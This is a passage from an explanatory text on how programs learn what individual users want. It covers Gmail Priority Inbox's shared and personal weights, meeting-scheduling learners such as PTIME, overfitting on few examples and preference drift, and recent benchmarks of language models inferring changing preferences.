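Three of the four did better with their own classifier than with a shared one, but Jaeger did so much worse that both averages come to about 0.67. The researchers investigated Jaeger's result but could not explain it. The comparison is also uneven because the personal classifiers had more kinds of features, while the shared ones had about four times as many training messages. Four people are too few to settle much. Still, the shared classifiers predicted which messages someone needed to answer about as well, on average, as the personal ones did, without any labels from that person.

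The shared classifiers still used facts about each user, such as how often she replied to a particular sender, which a program can work out from her past mail. The weight given to such a fact was the same for every user. If Alice often answers Bob and Daniel often answers Chris, the same rule will put Bob's messages first for Alice and Chris's first for Daniel. Much of what looks like a personal sense of importance may therefore come from general rules applied to each person's own history.

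A message can also be important without needing a reply. A program that ranked messages by whether they need a reply would put an invitation to a colleague's leaving lunch above a notice that the building will be shut tomorrow, because only the invitation needs an answer.

### Gmail's shared model and personal corrections

Google had to rank mail for millions of people, most of whom would never label a message. On 30 August 2010 it launched Priority Inbox, an experimental Gmail feature that separated important mail from the rest. Aberdeen (2010) introduced it in *Email overload?* as a way to deal with messages that were not spam but were often unimportant. Spam is easier to identify because most people agree on what it is.

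Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, explain how it worked. The system had plenty of data about people in general and very little about most individuals, so it combined two models. One learned from everybody's mail. The other learned only how a particular user differed from everybody else. The score of a message was the sum of the two,

*s* = Σ *f*ᵢ*g*ᵢ + Σ *f*ᵢ*w*ᵢ,

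where each *f*ᵢ is a feature of the message, *g*ᵢ is its shared weight and *w*ᵢ is the user's own correction to that weight. The personal part could also include features that the shared model lacked. The same logistic formula that RADAR used for detecting tasks then turned the score into a probability, *p*.

Some of the several hundred features were social, such as how much of a sender's mail the recipient usually read. Others covered the words in the message, the recipient's part in the conversation so far, and the labels her filters had applied.

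Suppose a notice about room closures goes to a mailing list. Alice manages meeting rooms and, in this example, Daniel does not. Both usually read this sender's mail. The weights are invented.

| Feature | Shared weight | Alice's correction | Daniel's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient reads most of this sender's mail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sent to a mailing list | −2.0 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| "Room" in the subject | none | 0.8 | none |
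| Total | −1.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

The shared model alone gives the notice a score of −1.0 and a probability of 0.27. Alice's corrections raise her score to 1.0 and the probability to 0.73, while Daniel's lower his to −1.5 and 0.18. A new Priority Inbox user would have no corrections yet, so the probability would be 0.27. New users therefore got a usable ranking at once, which PTIME had tried to achieve with its panels of questions. When Google improved the shared model, everyone benefited without losing their own corrections.

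### Opens, replies and corrections

Priority Inbox predicted the probability that the user would act on a message within a set period after it arrived, for example by opening it, replying to it or marking it as important. It used this as a stand-in for the message's importance. The system counted a message as unimportant if the user had an opportunity to see it and did nothing, but it did not learn from messages she had no opportunity to see, perhaps because she was on holiday.

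After each message the system compared its prediction with what the user had done. The error *e* was 1 − *p* if she had acted on the message and −*p* if she had ignored it. Each feature present in the message then had its personal weight raised or lowered by

(|*e*| − ε) / (‖*f*‖² + 1/(2*C*)),

where ε is a tolerance for small errors, ‖*f*‖² is the number of features present if each one is simply present or absent, and *C* sets how strongly the system reacts.

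Suppose Alice sees the notice about rooms and ignores it. The error is −0.73. With three features, a tolerance of 0.1 and a low *C* of 0.05, each of her three weights falls by about 0.05, and a second, similar notice would get a probability of 0.70 instead of 0.73. If she instead clicks the button that marks the message as unimportant, the system uses a higher *C*. With *C* = 5, each weight falls by about 0.20 and the probability drops to 0.60. Aberdeen and colleagues trusted these corrections more because they are deliberate, whereas people ignore messages for many reasons. Both times, the system lowers all three weights equally, although Alice may be tired of the mailing list and still want to hear about rooms.

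Opening a message is weak evidence that it matters. Aberdeen and colleagues noticed that many people open a lot of mail that is interesting rather than important. A message can also be important without being opened, as when Alice learns all she needs from the subject line "Today's meeting moved to 3 pm".

The system also needed a threshold score above which it would mark a message important. People differed greatly in how much mail they wanted marked, and the Google team could not predict this from users' behavior. Two people might open and answer the same messages, yet one would want ten a day marked important and the other fifty. The system therefore had to learn each person's threshold from explicit corrections. When someone repeatedly marked messages as important, or repeatedly marked them as unimportant, the system adjusted that person's threshold immediately.

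Users could also state their preferences directly by setting up filters that always marked certain mail as important or unimportant, as Aberdeen explained in the launch announcement. For a case like the caterer's, this is much quicker than learning. Alice can write a filter for the caterer's address before the program has any examples to learn from, and delete it when the visit is over.

### What Google measured

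Priority Inbox correctly predicted whether people would act on a message about 80 per cent of the time. It missed messages that people acted on three or four times as often as it flagged messages that they didn't. Aberdeen and colleagues argue that many of these misses were not real mistakes, because people read mail that they would admit is unimportant. That is plausible, but it also means that the 80 per cent figure doesn't measure how often the system was right about importance. The figure was two or three points higher for people who actively used the feature, because putting a message in the important section makes people more likely to open it. PTIME had the same problem with users who took the first option on its list.

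Users' own corrections are a better test. On 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand, the shared model alone was wrong 45 per cent of the time. Adding personal weights reduced this to 38 per cent, and adding personal thresholds reduced it to 31 per cent. These figures don't measure error across a whole inbox, because people mostly mark messages that the program has got wrong. But they do show the difference between a model of people in general and one that also allows for the individual, a comparison that neither PTIME's developers nor RADAR's had made with real users.

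The result is good evidence that users differ in what they consider important and that a program can learn some of these differences. Half of the improvement came from each person's threshold, a single number that reflects how much mail they want marked as important. The personal weights may have reflected people's jobs as much as their tastes, as Alice's extra points for "room" do.

Google also found that the roughly 2,000 employees who used Priority Inbox spent 6 per cent less time reading email, and 13 per cent less time reading unimportant email, than colleagues who received similar amounts. Aberdeen and colleagues do not say that they assigned the feature at random, so employees who already wanted to spend less time on email may have been quicker to turn it on. For someone who reads email for an hour a day, a 6 per cent saving is a little under four minutes.

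## Why do few examples and changing preferences cause errors?

Every message in a Gmail inbox can become a training example, so a busy person supplies dozens a day. PTIME got an example only when its user arranged a meeting and chose one of the options. Someone who arranged two meetings a week would make about 100 choices in a year, and by then some of the early ones might no longer reflect what she wanted.

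### Twenty-eight coefficients and two meetings a week

Suppose Alice arranges two meetings a week for 50 weeks a year, PTIME always offers her ten options, and one request in five is over-constrained.

| Period | Choices | Pairwise comparisons | Over-constrained choices | Comparisons from those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 2 | 18 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| A quarter | 25 | 225 | 5 | 45 |
| A year | 100 | 900 | 20 | 180 |

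The 225 comparisons from one quarter provide less evidence for estimating 28 coefficients than 225 independent comparisons would, because the nine comparisons from each menu all come from a single click. If Alice clicks the wrong line, the learner can receive nine wrong comparisons at once.

Information theory gives a rough idea of the difference. Nine separate yes-or-no answers, each equally likely to go either way, carry 9 bits of information, while one choice among ten equally likely options carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A choice carries less information as the program improves and Alice's choices become easier to predict. If she takes the first option nine times out of ten, and is otherwise equally likely to take any of the others, each choice carries only about 0.8 bits.

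Easy, under-constrained requests cause a bigger problem. Every option keeps the full length and includes everybody, so the options may differ only in their time and in how well that time suits the other participants. The remaining five criteria then score 1 throughout. PTIME's interaction term for two criteria uses the lower of their scores, so pairing time with any of those five just repeats the time score. Of the model's 28 features, 13 vary across the options, but six of these are copies of the time score, six are copies of the score for other people's preferences, and one is the lower of those two scores. Alice's choices can therefore determine only three numbers, no matter how many easy requests she makes.

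The learner still has to divide each combined weight among its six copies. A ranking SVM penalizes large weights, so it divides them equally. If the combined weight for time is 0.6, the time criterion gets 0.1, and so does each of its five interactions, including the one with duration. The model now treats time and duration as complementary, although Alice has never had to give up either. When she later makes a hard request, an option at the perfect time with a duration score of 0.5 loses 0.05 points through this term alone, even though she may not mind short meetings at all.

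Berry and colleagues called over-constrained requests "interesting" and under-constrained ones "uninteresting", and listed this difference among the reasons their trials could not show whether the learning worked.

The learner learns about interactions slowly, even from hard requests. Suppose each hard request forces a trade-off among three of the seven criteria, with any three equally likely. Any two criteria then appear together in one hard request in seven. After a quarter, with five hard requests, each pair has a 46 per cent chance of never having appeared, so the learner has no direct evidence about roughly ten of the 21 interactions. After a year, about one pair has still not appeared, and the average pair has appeared three times.

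With so little evidence, a model with 28 coefficients can easily overfit. In general, a formula with 28 free weights can satisfy 28 unrelated comparisons, whichever way each one goes. If Alice chose at random from each of three menus, a program could usually still find weights that ranked all three of her choices first, because three menus supply only 27 comparisons. Those weights would not help predict her fourth choice. PTIME's limits on the coefficients removed only some of this freedom. A plain weighted sum, with its seven weights, can often fit a random choice from a single menu too, but it fails sooner than the larger model as menus are added. If it still fits after many of Alice's choices, it has probably found a real pattern.

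### Making do with few examples

The simplest remedy is to use fewer coefficients. The program could start with a weighted sum that has seven weights, and add interactions between aspects of a meeting only when the user's choices repeatedly contradicted the sum. A weighted sum assumes that how much Alice cares about one aspect never depends on another. This assumption does little harm on easy requests, but it is false for someone like Bob, who likes compromises. His choices would contradict the sum fairly soon, because no weighted sum can rank his favourite option first.

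Stated preferences give the learner a starting point, but they assume that people know what they want and can express it in the program's terms. The weak results from PTIME's panels gave little support to this assumption. Oh and Smith suggested asking for less, perhaps only whether the user is a morning or an afternoon person. An organisation chart could supply a first estimate of how much each attendee matters to her. The program would then revise both based on how she scheduled meetings. The chart needs no effort from Alice, but using it assumes that higher-ranked people matter more to her. She may care more about a junior colleague she is training than about a director she rarely meets.

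The program could also borrow other users' choices, which assumes that Alice resembles them. Suppose her colleagues shorten a meeting 70 per cent of the time and move it at full length 30 per cent of the time. The program could treat this as ten earlier choices by Alice, seven of them for the shorter meeting. If she then keeps the full length twice, the estimated chance that she shortens a meeting is zero from her own record alone, but 7/12, or 58 per cent, with the borrowed choices. This caution helps if Alice is a typical user who happened to have two unusual requests. But if she always prefers the full length, the program will keep ranking the shorter meeting first until she has chosen against it five times. At five hard requests a quarter, that takes at least three months. Borrowing works worst for people with unusual preferences, who have the most to gain from a personal assistant.

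Gmail's shared model with personal corrections borrowed from real users on a large scale, while the assistant in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* borrows from simulated ones. Language models play a large number of users, and the assistant learns from them how preferences are generally structured. Once on a real person's device, it uses that person's feedback to adjust how much attention it gives to five broad kinds of preference, including scheduling, autonomy and communication. This leaves much less to learn about each person, but the method assumes that simulated users differ from one another in the same ways as real people do.

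### When old choices stop being a guide

Preference drift, or change over time in what a person wants, makes older examples misleading. This makes scarce data harder to deal with, because the easiest way to have more examples is to keep the old ones.

Suppose a professor using the Calendar Apprentice, Carnegie Mellon's 1994 program, sees her students on Thursday mornings all autumn. A decision tree trained on that term would correctly suggest Thursday mornings until Christmas. If she took on a seminar in the spring and wanted Thursdays clear to prepare, the same tree would be wrong from the first week of term, because all its autumn examples would still favor Thursday mornings.

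How quickly should a scheduling program discount old choices? Suppose Alice arranges one meeting every Friday, and for 40 weeks she always chooses nine o'clock over eleven. Then she starts taking her daughter to school on Fridays and always chooses eleven. A simple learner gives her newest choice a weight of 1 and reduces the weight of every older choice by a fixed proportion each week. It then adds up the weights for each hour and ranks the hour with the higher total first.

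| Share of weight kept each week | Fridays before eleven ranks first | Weight of a choice after 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41 | 1.00 |
| 98% | 22 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 7 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.05 |

A learner that never forgets needs 41 Fridays, which is longer than most school years. One that keeps 80 per cent needs only four.

But suppose that Alice also meets an auditor once every 13 weeks, and always gives up a better hour to get the room next to the archive. All her other meetings are in her usual room, so only these choices involve location. With 80 per cent retention, each choice falls to about a twentieth of its original weight by the auditor's next visit. When Alice makes her fifth such request, the previous four together count for 0.06 of a fresh choice, so the program gives almost no weight to a year of consistent choices. Faster forgetting also makes accidents more serious.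 A learner that kept only 40 per cent of each choice's weight per week would switch to eleven after one Friday, so one careless click would outweigh 40 deliberate ones.

The program can avoid this by reducing the weight of an old choice only when a newer one involves the same trade-off. It would still take four Fridays to learn about the school run. Alice's four choices for the auditor would have a combined weight of 2.95, since no other meeting has involved location in the meantime. The method assumes that a preference stays the same until there is evidence against it. If Alice stopped caring about the archive in March, the program would adjust only after she had chosen another room a few times, which could take most of a year at one visit a quarter.

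In their 2005 design paper for PTIME, Berry and colleagues write that a useful agent must adapt to the user's "changing needs", but their 2007 paper describes no rule that gives older choices less weight than newer ones. PTIME did gradually reduce α, the weight of the preferences that users had stated in the panels. This makes sense for answers given on the first day, but it could cause problems later. If Alice went back to the panels after a year to say that location now mattered to her, her new answer would be the newest and clearest evidence available, but it would get the low weight intended for her old answers unless the program also reset α.

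RADAR's calendar agent did not give older votes less weight either. Oh and Smith discounted votes to account for a crowded calendar and for rank, but they assumed that a user's preferences for different times of day did not change.

Even with a perfect rate of forgetting, neither design could have represented the school run properly, so each would have attributed the change to the features it had. Oh and Smith's curve gave nine o'clock the same value every day, so each time Alice refused nine on a Friday, the agent would have counted it against nine on Tuesdays too. PTIME's learner could not change which times counted as good, so if Alice turned down a slot with a high time score, it could only lower its estimate of how much she cared about time.

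### One click, several explanations

The school run may not have changed Alice's preferences. She may like nine o'clock as much as ever but be unavailable because she is at the school gate. The first time she picks eleven, at least three explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

| Why Alice chose eleven | Next Friday | A Friday in the school holidays | Next Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
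| She has gone off early meetings | Eleven | Eleven | Eleven |
| She has a school run on Fridays | Eleven | Nine | Nine |
| She clicked the wrong line | Nine | Nine | Nine |

In all three cases, the program gets the same training example, in which Alice chose eleven over nine. If her preference has changed, the program should revise its general view of mornings. If her context has changed, it should make an exception that lasts as long as the context does. If the choice was an accident, it should change nothing. The program can't tell from the click which case applies, but Alice's later choices will gradually make it clear.

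A scheduling program can estimate how likely it is that a preference has changed for good. Suppose that in any given week there is a 2 per cent chance that Alice acquires a lasting reason to avoid nine o'clock on Fridays, and a 5 per cent chance that a slip or a one-off appointment makes her choose eleven. After she first chooses eleven, the probability of a lasting reason is 2/(2 + 5), or 29 per cent. After she does so two weeks in a row, it is about 89 per cent, because one-off causes rarely occur in successive weeks. A program using this estimate would ignore a single odd choice and adapt after two, while keeping what it had learned about the auditor. It would still need to know the two rates, which surely differ from person to person.

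Evidence about how often people's preferences change is fairly new. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. About every two weeks, participants rated 52 everyday preferences about matters such as food, daily rhythms and work style on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, named six preferences it might affect, and rated those six before and after.

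Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5 per cent were followed by a change of at least three points in two to five of the six ratings. The events did not necessarily cause all of these changes, since people may rate the same thing differently from one fortnight to the next. Although participants had chosen the preferences they thought most likely to change, more than four in five events were not followed by such a shift. An assistant that discarded what it knew about Alice whenever something new happened in her life would therefore usually lose good information.

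Asking the user whether a change is temporary would often be easier than inferring it. When Alice first picks eleven, the program could let her tick "just this week" or "from now on". PTIME's developers had ruled out questions asked only to help the program learn, but this one would appear only when a choice contradicted a well-established pattern.

### Language models as learners of preferences

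Language models start with far more general knowledge than PTIME had. Without any examples from the user, they can predict that a school run happens in the morning and stops during the holidays. Recent tests suggest that this knowledge doesn't make them good at learning what one person wants.

The calendar benchmark in *PEARL* covers ten simulated users from two invented organisations, each with 104 decisions over a year. In the main test, five events overlapped each time, and the model had to accept one and decline the rest. It received feedback after every decision and could look back at up to 20 earlier rounds. GPT-5 chose the wrong event 35 per cent of the time, compared with the 80 per cent expected from guessing, but it improved little with experience. Its error rate was only 9 per cent lower in the last quarter than in the first, and some smaller models got slightly worse. Much of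 GPT-5's success therefore probably came from general knowledge about which meetings matter in an office.

A lack of examples can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to do far better on the same decisions. The training rewarded the model for choosing the right event and for keeping written notes on the user's priorities. Its error rate fell from 45 to 12 per cent, and it made 76 per cent fewer errors in the last quarter than in the first. Giving the untrained model the same kind of notebook only reduced its error rate to 41 per cent, because it was not good at working out what to store.

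The simulated users were simpler than real ones. The researchers derived each user's priorities from a role, such as the head of a research laboratory, so a model could do well by learning what people in that role usually prioritize. The priorities also stayed fixed for the whole year, so the benchmark tests whether a model can infer preferences but not whether it can keep up as they change. The researchers point out that real decisions can depend on tiredness or not being in the mood for meetings, neither of which appears in a calendar.

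Li and colleagues tested drift directly, but in simulated chats that were mostly about emotional support, storytelling and romance, not office work. Each of 360 simulated users had a six-month history of conversations. A life event might change several of a user's preferences, and she would mention the event without saying what she now preferred. One user, for example, liked Socratic discussion until she became a chief executive, after which she wanted direct frameworks. The model then had to pick from five replies the one that suited the user's current preferences. If a preference had changed, one of the wrong replies usually matched the old preference.

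The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8 per cent of the time, and ten models did worse than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Scores below chance are possible because the researchers kept only questions that five models, including some of the 25, had got wrong without seeing the history. When the models made mistakes, they picked the outdated preference 29.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 25 per cent if they had chosen evenly among the four wrong options. They were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both effects were very consistent across models but small, and the models had nearly as much trouble identifying preferences that had never changed.

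A further test gives stronger evidence that models have trouble updating preferences, apart from any trouble finding the relevant messages. The researchers took 200 changed preferences and removed all but the relevant conversations from the history, so that models no longer had to search thousands of messages. This did not help two of the newest models. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0 per cent, compared with 28.5 per cent on the full history, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.0 per cent, compared with 63.5. Accuracy rose by 22 and 11 points, respectively, when the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, because the models had failed to infer it from the relevant conversations.

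It is less clear that this conclusion is always right. To check 60 questions, the researchers showed three people the user's old preference and the conversation about the life event, and asked them to choose the new preference from five options. The majority choice matched the benchmark's answer 86.7 per cent of the time. These people had never met the user, so they must have relied on what people usually want after such an event. A real chief executive might still enjoy Socratic discussion, and an assistant that had learned to expect the usual change would be wrong about her.
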